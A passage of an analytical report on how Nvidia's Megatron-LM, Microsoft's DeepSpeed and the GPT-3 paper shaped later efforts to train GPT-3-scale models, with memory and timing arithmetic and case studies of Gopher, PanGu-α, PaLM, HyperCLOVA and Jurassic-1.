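| Method | Bytes per parameter on each chip (N chips) | Memory per chip for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 16 | 2,800 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 4 + 12/N | 702 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2 + 14/N | 352 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 16/N | 2.7 GB |

Stages 1 and 2 help a lot with smaller models, but on their own they cannot fit GPT-3 onto any chip of the time, because every chip still holds all 350 gigabytes of parameters. They have to be combined with tensor parallelism. If 16 chips in a server split each layer, stage 2 brings the total down to about 24 gigabytes per chip, which fits on a V100 with a little room for activations.

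Rajbhandari and colleagues tested this combination. A 100-billion-parameter model ran on 400 V100s at over 38 teraFLOP/s per chip, about 30% of peak, and they report running models of up to 170 billion parameters efficiently. Users could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without tensor or pipeline parallelism, and so without changing their model's code. Microsoft had already used ZeRO to train its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, the largest dense model before GPT-3.

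### What was public when

How much the code could help a follower depended on when the follower started.

| Capability | Library | Public | Relative to the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Megatron-LM | by September 2019 | at least 8 months before |
| ZeRO stage 1 | DeepSpeed | February 2020 | 3 months before |
| ZeRO stage 2 | DeepSpeed | May 2020 | same month |
| Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism together | DeepSpeed | September 2020 | over 3 months after |
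| Pipeline parallelism | Megatron-LM | by April 2021 | at most 11 months after |
| ZeRO stage 3 | DeepSpeed | by April 2021 | at most 11 months after |

Rajbhandari and colleagues had promised the code for everything they tested by the end of May 2020, with stage 3 to follow. In September 2020, Microsoft announced that DeepSpeed combined all three kinds of parallelism. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSpeed did this first, with models of up to a trillion parameters, but report that their own version ran faster, at 52% of peak against 36%. They attribute the difference partly to newer chips and connections.

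The change is visible in Megatron-LM's repository, where Narayanan merged a branch for pipeline parallelism. The branch replaced the single option for splitting a model with two, which set the number of chips sharing each layer and the number of pipeline stages. It was merged by April 2021, when the paper on the new version appeared.

A lab that started replicating GPT-3 in June 2020 could download code for tensor parallelism and the first two stages of ZeRO. These were enough to fit a model of GPT-3's size into memory, but the lab had to work out how to arrange them itself. By spring 2021, it could download several working arrangements and measurements of how fast each one ran.

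Narayanan and colleagues also tuned the later code on the GPT-3 paper's architecture, batch size and token count, which they used as a standard test case. This makes the contributions of the paper and the code harder to separate, because a lab that used Megatron-LM in 2021 benefited from the published recipe both by reading it and by using software that Nvidia had already tuned for it.

Nvidia had a reason to release the code because it sells chips. Shevlane's interviews on the replication of GPT-2 show how much such code could matter even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate, spent about 200 hours on his attempt in 2019, using cloud computing from Google that he valued at $43,000. He had hardly used the software before. OpenAI had released the code for GPT-2's architecture, which Leahy called "basically 80% of what you need", but he wrote the training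 code himself. His model was clearly worse than GPT-2.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came closer to replicating GPT-2 in August 2019. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten versions, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the computing was wasted and that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. They had used Google's own chips because Nvidia's would have required much more code. Nvidia then published Megatron-LM, which removed that obstacle. Gokaslan said that with Megatron and enough money, a high school student could train a GPT-2-like model. An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that Nvidia wants people to be able to train large models on its chips because it sells them, but has less reason to give away the trained weights.

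Gokaslan was talking about models of GPT-2's size, which Megatron-LM could train on one server. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger, and the 2019 code handled it badly. On the software side, the 2021 code made his remark much more plausible for GPT-3.

### What the right layout was worth

Narayanan and colleagues give a formula for training time:

time ≈ 8TP/(nX),

where T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of chips and X the speed of each chip in FLOP per second. The usual count is 6 operations per parameter and token. The extra 2 come from repeating the forward pass to save memory. For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s at 140 teraFLOP/s each:

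8 × 300 billion × 175 billion / (1,024 × 1.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days.

An A100 has a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, so this is 45% utilization. But a quarter of the operations only repeat earlier computations, and without them utilization is 34%. Labs differ in whether they count the repeated operations, so comparing their figures requires adjusting for this.

Narayanan and colleagues measured the layout's effect by running GPT-3's architecture in two ways on the same chips with the same batch size, and calculating how long each would take to train on 300 billion tokens.

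| A100s | ZeRO stage 3 alone | Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days | 6 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days | 31 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days | 51 days |

The better layout saves a month on 768 chips but little time on 384. With ZeRO alone, doubling the cluster from 768 to 1,536 chips saves no time. Because the batch stays the same size, each chip has half as many sequences to process, but it still has to fetch nearly all of the model's parameters from the others, so the network becomes the bottleneck.

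The estimate of a month saved is fair only for a lab that would otherwise have used ZeRO stage 3 by itself. Nvidia's team, which ran the comparison, points out that combining ZeRO with tensor parallelism might have narrowed the gap. A lab could also lose time by choosing tensor and pipeline sizes poorly, which cut speed by up to half in Nvidia's tests. Merging small operations, so that chips spend less time moving data in and out of memory, raised the speed for GPT-3 by 19%, from 113 to 135 teraFLOP/s.

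The rule that prevents the worst losses can be stated in three sentences, and any lab could use it once Nvidia had published it. A lab that had to work out the rule itself would have spent engineers' time and chip time on tests, or accepted a slower training run.

Nvidia timed a few hundred training steps for each configuration and extrapolated these figures, so none of them comes from a finished model. Runs that short can show how fast the software is, but not whether the loss will still be falling after 50,000 steps.

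### The recipe as a script

Nvidia's repository later included a script for training GPT-3 itself. A copy of the README from 2024, kept by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, lists it as `train_gpt3_175b_distributed.sh`. (One line calls it a script for a 345-million-parameter model on a single GPU, apparently left over from an older example.)

A script of this kind lists the options that a user passes to Megatron-LM's training program, such as the learning rate and the tensor-parallel size. According to the README, the GPT example uses cosine decay for the learning rate and GPT's method of splitting text into tokens. The user adds the locations of the training text, the vocabulary files and a folder for checkpoints, then starts the run.

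Without such a script, someone has to convert the training details in the GPT-3 paper into Megatron-LM's settings. Megatron-LM can measure a run in samples, each one a full sequence, while the paper gives most lengths in tokens. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens become 146,484,375 samples, the 260 billion tokens of learning-rate decay become 126,953,125, and the batch of 3.2 million tokens becomes about 1,536. The arithmetic is simple, but a mistake can spoil a month of training without causing an error message. A ready-made script leaves the conversion, and the risk of getting it wrong, to people who know the software.

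It is unclear how many of the early followers had the script, since the copy dates from well after their models. Nvidia did publish other working configurations in 2021. According to its *Releases* page, version 2.5 of Megatron-LM added "scripts for sc21", meaning that year's supercomputing conference, where the paper by Narayanan and colleagues appeared.

Nvidia was still using GPT-3's architecture as a test case in 2024. That year's README lists runs on 96 to 4,608 H100s, GPUs two generations newer than the V100, with 47% utilization on the smallest cluster and 42% on the largest. By then Nvidia had turned the core of Megatron-LM into a supported product, Megatron-Core.

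PyTorch now has a built-in version of DeepSpeed's central idea, which is to divide parameters, gradients and optimizer data among chips. This version, FSDP2, works much like ZeRO stage 3. Nvidia's release notes for its NeMo training framework, as of version 26.02 in early 2026, describe a component that uses FSDP2 to train models under 40 billion parameters. The component adds PyTorch's own pipeline parallelism for larger models and accepts training text in Megatron-Core's format. PyTorch now includes part of what a lab in 2020 had to assemble from two research projects.

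### Nvidia and Microsoft train a model with it

In October 2021 the two companies announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters, then the largest of its kind. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Megatron-LM split each layer among the eight A100 GPUs in a server. DeepSpeed linked 35 such servers into a pipeline, which held one copy of the model on 280 A100s, and ran several copies in parallel.

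The model trained on 270 billion tokens, using 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. It ran on 2,240 chips at 126 teraFLOP/s per chip, about 40% of peak. In a benchmark, Narayanan and colleagues had measured 159 teraFLOP/s per chip for a model of the same shape on the same number of chips. The joint system used DeepSpeed's pipelines and a somewhat smaller batch, and either may explain part of the gap. Even though the code's own developers worked on the run, the benchmark did not reliably predict its speed.

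Smith and colleagues relied heavily on the GPT-3 paper. They used the same Adam settings, gradient clipping and weight decay, and increased the batch size over 12 billion tokens, the top of the range that Brown and colleagues give. They also filtered web text by the same method, but more leniently. Their filter used an exponent of 3 instead of OpenAI's 9, so a document with the lowest possible score had a 1 in 8 chance of being kept, compared with 1 in 512. Much of the rest of their text came from the Pile, an open dataset that EleutherAI had assembled.

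Nobody had published a learning rate for a dense model of this size, so they plotted the rates in the GPT-3 paper against model size and extended the trend to 530 billion parameters, which gave 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. A straight line through the paper's two largest models, with both axes logarithmic, gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, close to the rate they chose. OpenAI's tuning therefore saved effort even for a model three times the size of GPT-3.

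Smith and colleagues call training stability "a fundamental challenge" at this scale, and name three things that directly affected it.

- **Learning rate.** A higher rate made the run less stable.
- **Starting values.** The software draws the initial parameters at random from a bell curve, and the run failed to converge if the curve was too wide. They settled on a standard deviation of about √(1/(3 × width)), which is 0.004 for their model. Shoeybi and colleagues had used 0.02 for their much smaller models in 2019, five times as much.
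- **Adam's β2.** They lowered it to 0.95 to reduce spikes in the loss.

Labs could copy that β2 from the GPT-3 paper starting in 2020, but Smith and colleagues did not publish a reason for it until January 2022.

Their one-paragraph account of stability does not mention how many runs failed before they found the right starting values, how often the loss spiked, or what the engineers did when it spiked. They had written both libraries and had one of the best clusters in the world. If even they had to find a workable initialization by trial and error, the code cannot have contained it.

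The resulting model was a modest improvement on GPT-3. Given a few worked examples, it correctly predicted the last word of a test passage 87.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for GPT-3.

### What efficient code leaves unsolved

Naver, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and Meta later built large models with parts of this software, but each still had to deal with several problems that the software does not address.

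Efficient software reduces the bill for compute but leaves it very large. Nvidia estimates that training GPT-3 would take seven months on 512 V100s. The 34-day estimate assumes 1,024 A100s, or about 35,000 chip-days without a single failure. It also assumes a network like that of Selene, the Nvidia supercomputer on which Narayanan and colleagues ran their tests, where each server has eight network cards for traffic between chips. The researchers attribute their results to optimizing software and hardware together, and warn that slower connections would hurt performance. A lab with a cheaper network could run the same code and get a different speed, and would have to search again for the best layout.

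Hardware faults are another problem. The libraries can save and load checkpoints, but someone has to notice that a chip has failed, replace it and restart the run. The checkpoints are also large. Narayanan and colleagues report 13.8 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. In proportion, one checkpoint of GPT-3 would take about 2.4 terabytes, and a long run produces many of them. Saving more often takes more storage and writing time but loses less work in a crash, so the best interval depends on how often the cluster fails.

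Megatron-LM also supported only a limited set of operations and models, as Rajbhandari and colleagues noted. A lab that wanted to change the architecture had to work out how to divide the new parts among chips. Staying close to GPT-3 took less work, which probably made the first replications more alike than they would otherwise have been.

Stability is the hardest of these problems to solve with software. Megatron-LM has included loss scaling and gradient clipping since 2019, which prevent the simplest failures. But it applies whatever learning rate and initial values the user enters. If the loss jumps weeks into a run, the program keeps training, and the engineers have to decide whether to stop it.

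## Gopher, PanGu-α and PaLM: rivals that used their own software

Nvidia and Microsoft wrote Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed for GPUs. DeepMind and Google trained on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and Huawei and its partners trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. None of them could run the open code unmodified, so they wrote their own software. How quickly they produced a large model is the best available evidence of what a rival could do without the open code, although they could all read the papers describing it.

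| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 | Chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 | Google TPUv3 | JAX, Haiku |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 5.0 × 10²² | 0.16 | Huawei Ascend 910 | MindSpore |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | Google TPUs | Pathways |

The compute column is 6 × parameters × tokens, as before.

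### Gopher: seven months after the GPT-3 paper

DeepMind, a London lab with the same parent company as Google, was probably the first to outperform GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates its largest model, Gopher, to December 2020. Gopher trained for 38 days on 4,096 chips. It beat the best earlier results on about 81% of the 124 tasks compared.

DeepMind had a head start, though. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, had joined from OpenAI in October 2019. He later said that the lab began scaling up language models soon afterwards because it wanted them for alignment research, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". The work took up to 14 months from Irving's arrival, and only half of that time came after the GPT-3 paper. Laboratories in Collins's laser study learned by exchanging staff, and Irving's move was a contact of that kind. He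 worked on Gopher's training strategy and number formats, but there is no record of what he brought from OpenAI.

DeepMind built the software on JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing, and Haiku, its own library for building neural networks in JAX. Gopher's parameters and Adam's running averages took up 2.5 tebibytes, or 10 bytes per parameter, while each TPUv3 core had 16 gibibytes of memory, so at least 160 cores had to share one copy of the model. DeepMind used the ideas behind the open code but not the code itself. Rae and colleagues cite the 2019 Megatron-LM paper for splitting the matrices and the ZeRO paper for dividing the optimizer's data among chips.

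Google's hardware made those ideas easier to apply. On Nvidia's machines, tensor parallelism works well only inside a server of eight GPUs. A TPU pod connects 1,024 chips with fast links, and within a pod DeepMind needed no pipeline. Gopher was too big for one pod, so the engineers split its layers into stages and linked four pods in a pipeline, after checking the layout in a simulation. With batches of six million tokens, data and tensor parallelism together took up about 10% of the chips' time, pipelining took another 9%, and repeating forward passes to save memory took 17%. The run started with batches of three million tokens, at which pipelining took about twice as large a share.

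Gopher's training run was efficient, averaging 37 teraFLOP/s per chip, or about 30% of a TPUv3's peak of 123, excluding repeated operations. Nvidia's benchmark of GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s, published four months after Gopher finished training, reached 34% by the same count.

Building the training infrastructure also took many people. Rae and colleagues credit 23, including seven who worked on pipelining. Three of the people who worked on hardware efficiency were at Google, including James Bradbury, the first-named creator of JAX, and the team thanks two others for helping it understand how JAX runs programs. DeepMind could therefore ask the people who had written the software when it behaved unexpectedly.

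### What Gopher took from GPT-3, and what went wrong

Gopher's training recipe stays close to the one published for GPT-3. DeepMind used the same number of tokens, sequence length and optimizer. Its smaller models had peak learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁴ at 117 million parameters, 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 1.4 billion and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 7.1 billion. OpenAI used identical rates for its nearest model sizes, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. For Gopher itself, DeepMind chose 4 × 10⁻⁵, lower than the rate of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ given by extending the line through OpenAI's two largest models.

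To keep training stable, DeepMind also capped the length of the gradient at 0.25 for its two largest models, whereas OpenAI had capped it at 1. The lower cap reduced how far an unusual batch could move the parameters.

An appendix to the Gopher paper describes two lessons learned. The first concerns Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory than Adam because it stores one of the two running averages in compressed form. Adafactor worked well at 1.4 billion parameters. At 7.1 billion, the loss started to diverge slightly, even with half the learning rate that Adam tolerated, and larger models were worse. DeepMind used Adam for Gopher. Small trial runs do not reveal this kind of problem, but the GPT-3 paper was of some help because anyone who copied OpenAI's choice of Adam avoided it.

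The second lesson came too late for Gopher. To save memory, DeepMind kept the parameters only in bf16, without the more precise fp32 master copy. Ordinary rounding would then lose small updates, so DeepMind rounded at random. For example, an update of 0.0004 to a parameter just above 1 would raise it by 0.008, the gap to the next bf16 value, about one time in twenty and otherwise leave it unchanged, so that the average change was correct. Later analysis showed that many parameters had still gone many steps without changing, and that this had hurt the model. In tests with 417 million parameters, restoring the fp32 copy removed the loss in quality. Dividing that copy among the chips, as in ZeRO, meant that each chip needed little memory to store its share.

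A master copy was already a normal part of half-precision training, and a lab that used DeepSpeed in the ordinary way would have had one by default. Gopher's expert team wrote its own software and left this good practice out, and the model was too expensive to train again.

Other labs could not learn from Gopher for a year, because DeepMind did not publish the paper until December 2021. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published it about nine months earlier.

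### PanGu-α: the same layout on Chinese chips

PanGu-α is a Chinese-language model from Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen that led the project. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described it in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. Some of the model's training text dates from December 2020, so the main run probably took place in early 2021. The laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* presents the project as a demonstration of a wholly domestic system, from the chips to the cloud platform.

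The software was MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch. For Megatron-LM, Nvidia's engineers had worked out by hand where to cut a transformer's matrices and where the chips must add up their partial results. With MindSpore's Auto-parallel module, engineers write the model as if for one chip and attach a short note to each operation specifying how to split it. For a multiplication spread over four chips, the note might specify cutting the input into two blocks of rows and the weights into two blocks of columns, so that each chip handles one of the four pairings. The software works out where partial sums will arise and inserts the all-reduce operations that add them up. If one operation leaves its output cut in a way that the next cannot use, the software also finds an efficient way to rearrange the pieces.

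This saves writing code, but someone still has to decide how to divide the model. PCNL calls MindSpore the first framework to support fully automatic parallelism, but Zeng and colleagues list an automatic search for the best division as future work.

They divided the 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers, one stage to a server. Each server split its stage's matrices among its eight chips. One copy of the model filled 16 × 8 = 128 chips in one rack, and 16 racks trained copies in parallel, using all 2,048 chips. As in ZeRO, the software divided the optimizer's data among the copies. It also repeated forward passes to save memory.

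Apart from the numbers, this is the arrangement that Narayanan and colleagues recommend for Nvidia's GPUs. Their paper came out in the same month, too late for the PanGu-α team to have used it, although the general idea of combining data, tensor and pipeline parallelism was already public through DeepSpeed. The two teams used different chips but arrived at much the same layout, probably because both had fast links inside a server and slower ones outside. A strong team could apparently work out the rule from its own network, so the published version saved it less time than it would have saved a novice.

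The GPT-3 paper clearly influenced PanGu-α. Zeng and colleagues say that GPT-3 inspired their choice of architecture, and they followed OpenAI's method for filtering web text. Their settings for Adam's β2 also suggest GPT-3's influence. They used the usual 0.999 for the model with 2.6 billion parameters and 0.98 for the one with 13 billion, but OpenAI's value of 0.95 for the largest. The largest model also has the same weight decay as GPT-3, while the smaller ones have a tenth of it. The largest model's learning rate, however, is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a third of GPT-3's, which is a safe choice but makes a model learn more slowly.

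### Why PanGu-α is a weaker match than its size suggests

With 207 billion parameters PanGu-α is larger than GPT-3, but it saw much less text. ActuIA's *Focus on PanGu-Alpha, the language model built with 25 billion more parameters* puts its training at 40 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP,

or about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. (ActuIA contrasts the 40 billion with 499 billion for GPT-3. That is the size of OpenAI's whole collection, of which GPT-3 saw 300 billion tokens' worth.)

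PanGu-α's token count is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues also list how many times the model passed through each source of text, and those passes would add up to about 317 billion tokens, enough to put PanGu-α above GPT-3 in compute. But the list implies that the model read seven times as much from public datasets as from e-books, while the sampling weights next to it give e-books the larger share. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 247*, a newsletter that covered the paper within days, also noted that the model had trained on far fewer tokens than GPT-3. The low estimate is therefore more believable.

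It also fits the results. Zeng and colleagues write that the loss was still falling when training stopped, and they call their models "under-trained". Halfway through training the largest model, they moved half of the chips to other experiments. Its final training loss was 2.49, against 2.58 for the model with 13 billion parameters. That is a small gain for almost 16 times the size, though the smaller model trained on a different selection of text. They ran their benchmark tests only on the two smaller models. For the largest, there are perplexity figures and sample texts, and PCNL explained that testing it was slow and still under way.

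PanGu-α shows that a group with its own chips and software could get a model of this size running within a year, but it is poor evidence that the group could have trained GPT-3 in that time. The engineers kept the software running for 260,000 steps, more than twice as many as GPT-3's, but on the low estimate each batch held only about 150,000 tokens.

Huawei stayed with this approach. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the company trained a large sparse model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilization, and that the model performed comparably to DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model of that year.

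### PaLM and its loss spikes

Google announced PaLM in April 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Synced (2022) reported that it was the first big test of Pathways, a system for coordinating chips across several TPU pods, which Google had introduced weeks before. The run was very efficient, with 46% utilization not counting repeated operations. Google's engineers still had trouble keeping the loss down, although Google had more experience with this hardware than anyone.

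PaLM's training loss spiked roughly 20 times even though gradient clipping was on throughout, according to *COPUS* (2026), a later paper on choosing batch sizes. The spikes came at irregular intervals, some late in the run. Google's smaller models had no such spikes, so Google could not have predicted them from smaller trial runs.

The engineers couldn't explain the spike. They restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, which covered the text the model had seen just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at that point.

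The text in the skipped batches did not cause the spikes by itself. The engineers tested this by training again on the batches from around a spike, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike occurred. A spike seems to have required certain batches to arrive while the parameters were in a certain state, so cleaning the data beforehand could not have ruled spikes out.

Later work only partly supports this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports that the same text caused a spike in one ordering of the data and not in another, but filtering out long repetitions made spikes rarer. Experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) suggest that skipping batches only delays spikes.

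Google's remedy took little extra compute. A table of training settings in Huawei Ascend's documentation gives PaLM's batches as one million tokens at first and four million later, so the run took at least 195,000 steps. Going back 100 steps 20 times repeats about 1% of that, plus any steps run before someone stopped the training. Somebody did have to be watching and know what to try. Google described the procedure in two sentences, which are enough for another lab to learn it, but published them in April 2022, after most of the first wave of followers had finished training. The procedure is still in use: *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes rolling a 375-billion-parameter model back to earlier checkpoints.

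The same table lists PaLM's optimizer as Adafactor, which DeepMind had found unstable. Google used a version without the memory-saving compression, which behaves much more like Adam, so the choice of Adafactor probably doesn't explain the spikes. Still, two labs with the same parent company made opposite decisions on a basic setting, so even experts had not yet agreed on how to train these models.

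### Were these labs typical followers?

DeepMind and Google may be poor guides to how hard replication was for others, because they had their own chips, a fast network connecting those chips, and easy access to JAX's developers. Rethink Priorities concludes that both labs already had more than enough engineering skill, data and computing power when GPT-3 appeared, but had not seen how useful such models would be. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models there, agreed that Google had the resources even before OpenAI did, but doubted that building such a model would have been a priority.

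DeepMind's seven-month delay shows that a lab of this kind did not need the open code, but not how long a start-up would have taken. Google's 23-month delay is an even worse measure of difficulty, because Google already had a dense model with 137 billion parameters by September 2021 and could probably have trained a GPT-3 much sooner if it had wanted to. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) credit GPT-3 in their announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, with first showing that large language models can learn a task from a few examples. The GPT-3 paper may have mattered most to Google as a reason to pay for training such a model.

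The other objection is that all of these labs had published help. They had the GPT-3 paper, and DeepMind built directly on the methods in the Megatron-LM and ZeRO papers. They are therefore not evidence of how long a follower would have taken if nobody had published anything, but they are more useful for separating the effect of the code from that of the papers. A paragraph is enough to explain how to split a transformer's matrices, and DeepMind could program that again in JAX. But it could not learn from a paper all the good practice that had accumulated in a working program, such as the fp32 master copy.

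PanGu-α partly answers the first objection, since Huawei's chips and software were much newer than Google's and had far fewer users. But Huawei made both, so its engineers could change the framework whenever the model needed it. All three projects had this advantage, unlike companies that bought or rented Nvidia's GPUs. To use its own software, such a company would have needed perhaps a couple of dozen specialists to write its own equivalent of Megatron-LM, when it could download the original for free.

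## HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1 and GPT-NeoX-20B: the first outside users of the open code

Naver, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI did not help write Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, but each used one or both to build a large model within 21 months of the GPT-3 paper. Their resources were very different. Naver, a South Korean internet conglomerate, had its own supercomputer. AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv start-up, had 60 employees and $35 million from investors, according to Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*. EleutherAI, Connor Leahy's volunteer collective, trained on chips that a cloud company lent it for free.

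| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA, largest | May 2021 | 204 billion | uncertain | 0.5 to 6.9 × 10²³ | 0.2 to 2.2 | uncertain |
| HyperCLOVA 82B | September 2021 | 82 billion | 150 billion | 7.4 × 10²² | 0.23 | up to 1,024 A100s |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 | over 800 GPUs |
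| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 0.18 | 96 A100s |

Only Jurassic-1 clearly matches GPT-3 in both size and compute.

### HyperCLOVA: a Korean GPT-3 on Nvidia's own hardware

Naver brought in its supercomputer in October 2020 and announced a Korean model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. The technical paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), came out that September. It documents eight models, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters, but not the 204-billion-parameter model.

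They built on Megatron-LM and trained on a cluster of 128 Nvidia servers with 1,024 A100s. The 82-billion-parameter model took 13.4 days to train on 150 billion tokens. If the whole cluster worked on it, each chip averaged

6 × 82 billion × 150 billion / (1,024 × 13.4 days) ≈ 62 teraFLOP/s,

or 20% of its peak. Nvidia's benchmark of GPT-3 on the same number of A100s reached 34%, counted the same way. At Nvidia's speed the run would have taken about 8 days. Some of the gap may come from Naver's smaller batch, 1,024 sequences instead of about 1,536, which left each chip less work between updates. Naver may also have been training several models at once, in which case fewer chips worked on this one and each ran faster than the estimate.

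The age of the code is another possible cause. Kim and colleagues cite only the 2019 version of Megatron-LM, which could split each layer across chips but could not place different layers on different chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 82-billion-parameter model needs 1.3 terabytes of memory, about twice what a server with eight of the largest A100s can hold. Naver must therefore have spread each layer over several servers, which is slow, or added pipeline stages or a way of dividing the optimizer's data to the 2019 code. Kim and colleagues don't say how they divided the model. Nvidia's pipeline code was public by April 2021, which was late for a model announced in May, so Naver probably had to do some of this work itself.

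The recipe needed less work, since Kim and colleagues use GPT-3's architecture and, for their six smallest models, the peak learning rates that OpenAI published for those sizes. They avoid the two apparent misprints in OpenAI's table of model sizes by using a width of 5,120 at 13 billion parameters and 16 attention heads at 1.3 billion.

OpenAI had published nothing on models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and Naver trained two models in that range. For the 39-billion-parameter model, it chose a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, which falls on a straight line between the rates for OpenAI's two largest models on logarithmic axes. For the 82-billion-parameter model, it chose 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, a little below the line. Both models scored better than Naver's 13-billion-parameter model in every Korean test that Kim and colleagues ran across all sizes. These scores were of limited use to labs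 working in English because the training text and tests were Korean.

Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean, so Naver could not copy OpenAI's data and instead collected 562 billion tokens, almost half of them from its blogging service. It also changed how the software splits text into tokens. GPT-3's method works on bytes, and a Korean character takes up three. Korean also attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so Naver first separated these with its own grammatical analyser. In tests with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the score for classifying news headlines from 48 to 59 and the share of exact answers in a reading test from 51% to 55%, although translation into English got slightly worse. A small and fairly cheap model was enough to test this change, whereas most questions about training stability need a larger one.

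Estimates of the largest model's training compute differ more than tenfold. A public database of large models lists 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without giving a source, which would mean the model was trained on only 44 billion tokens, about as few as PanGu-α. If it was trained on all of Naver's corpus once, the total is 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's. Naver trained the 82-billion-parameter model it offered to its product designers on 300 billion tokens. With as many tokens, the largest model would have used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3.

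The timing is consistent with all three estimates of the larger run's training compute. At the speed of the 82-billion-parameter run, the full cluster would have needed 10 days for the lowest estimate, 67 for the middle one and 124 for the highest, and Naver had about seven months. HyperCLOVA is therefore hard to use as evidence, because the well-documented run falls short of 100 billion parameters and the larger one has no reliable figure for training compute. Kim and colleagues also don't describe any loss spikes or restarts, so another lab could learn from them that the published recipe works in Korean, but not how hard it was to keep the run going.

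### Jurassic-1: a start-up matches GPT-3

AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1 Jumbo in August 2021, 15 months after the GPT-3 paper. In the short white paper *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) report that they built on both DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, citing the 2021 version of Megatron-LM. They combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, and used ZeRO to divide the optimizer's data.

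AI21 took the learning rate, batch size, warmup and number of training tokens from the GPT-3 paper. It says it used text from public sources and partly tried to reproduce the structure of OpenAI's data. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, add that AI21 confirmed privately that it had trained on the Pile, an open dataset from the volunteer group EleutherAI. The start-up got most of its software from Nvidia and Microsoft, but it still had to find the chips and the people.

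AI21 changed the shape of the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers, while Jurassic-1 has 76 wider ones:

| | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 76 |
| Width | 12,288 | 13,824 |
| Attention heads per layer | 96, each 128 wide | 96, each 144 wide |
| Vocabulary (distinct tokens) | 50,000 | 256,000 |

Jurassic-1's depth was based on a recent theory by Levine and others about how much a transformer can express at a given depth and width. The theory implies that each parameter count has a best number of layers, about 80 for 175 billion parameters. Lieber and colleagues chose 76 to suit the hardware. GPUs multiply matrices most efficiently when the width of a head is a multiple of 8. The number of heads has to divide evenly among the chips that share a layer, and the layers have to divide into pipeline stages with equal work, such as four stages of 19 layers each.

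By the formula used earlier for GPT-3, the layers contain

12 × 76 × 13,824² ≈ 174.3 billion

parameters, almost the same as GPT-3's 173.9 billion. The larger vocabulary accounts for most of the difference in total size, since the vectors for its tokens take up 3.6 billion parameters.

The new shape made each training step only 1.5% faster, but it made text generation up to 23% faster. A model generates one token at a time and must finish each layer before it starts the next, so having fewer layers shortens the wait for each token. The layers are wider, but chips can do the extra work in parallel. AI21 planned to sell access to the model, so running costs mattered a lot to the company.

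The vocabulary served the same purpose. It includes whole phrases, such as "bank accounts", as single tokens, and Lieber and colleagues needed 28% fewer tokens for the same English text than with GPT-3's vocabulary. Users' requests therefore took less computing. The 300 billion training tokens also covered about 39% more English text, and this required nothing extra except a larger table of vectors. AI21 could experiment with the vocabulary because it didn't have to work out everything else.

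Jurassic-1 performed about as well as GPT-3. Lieber and colleagues tested both models on ten tasks without worked examples, using OpenAI's API for GPT-3, and both averaged 66.7%. Jurassic-1 also predicted text better than GPT-3 in 16 of 19 collections, but that comparison is less convincing because most of the collections are part of the Pile, which Jurassic-1 had been trained on.

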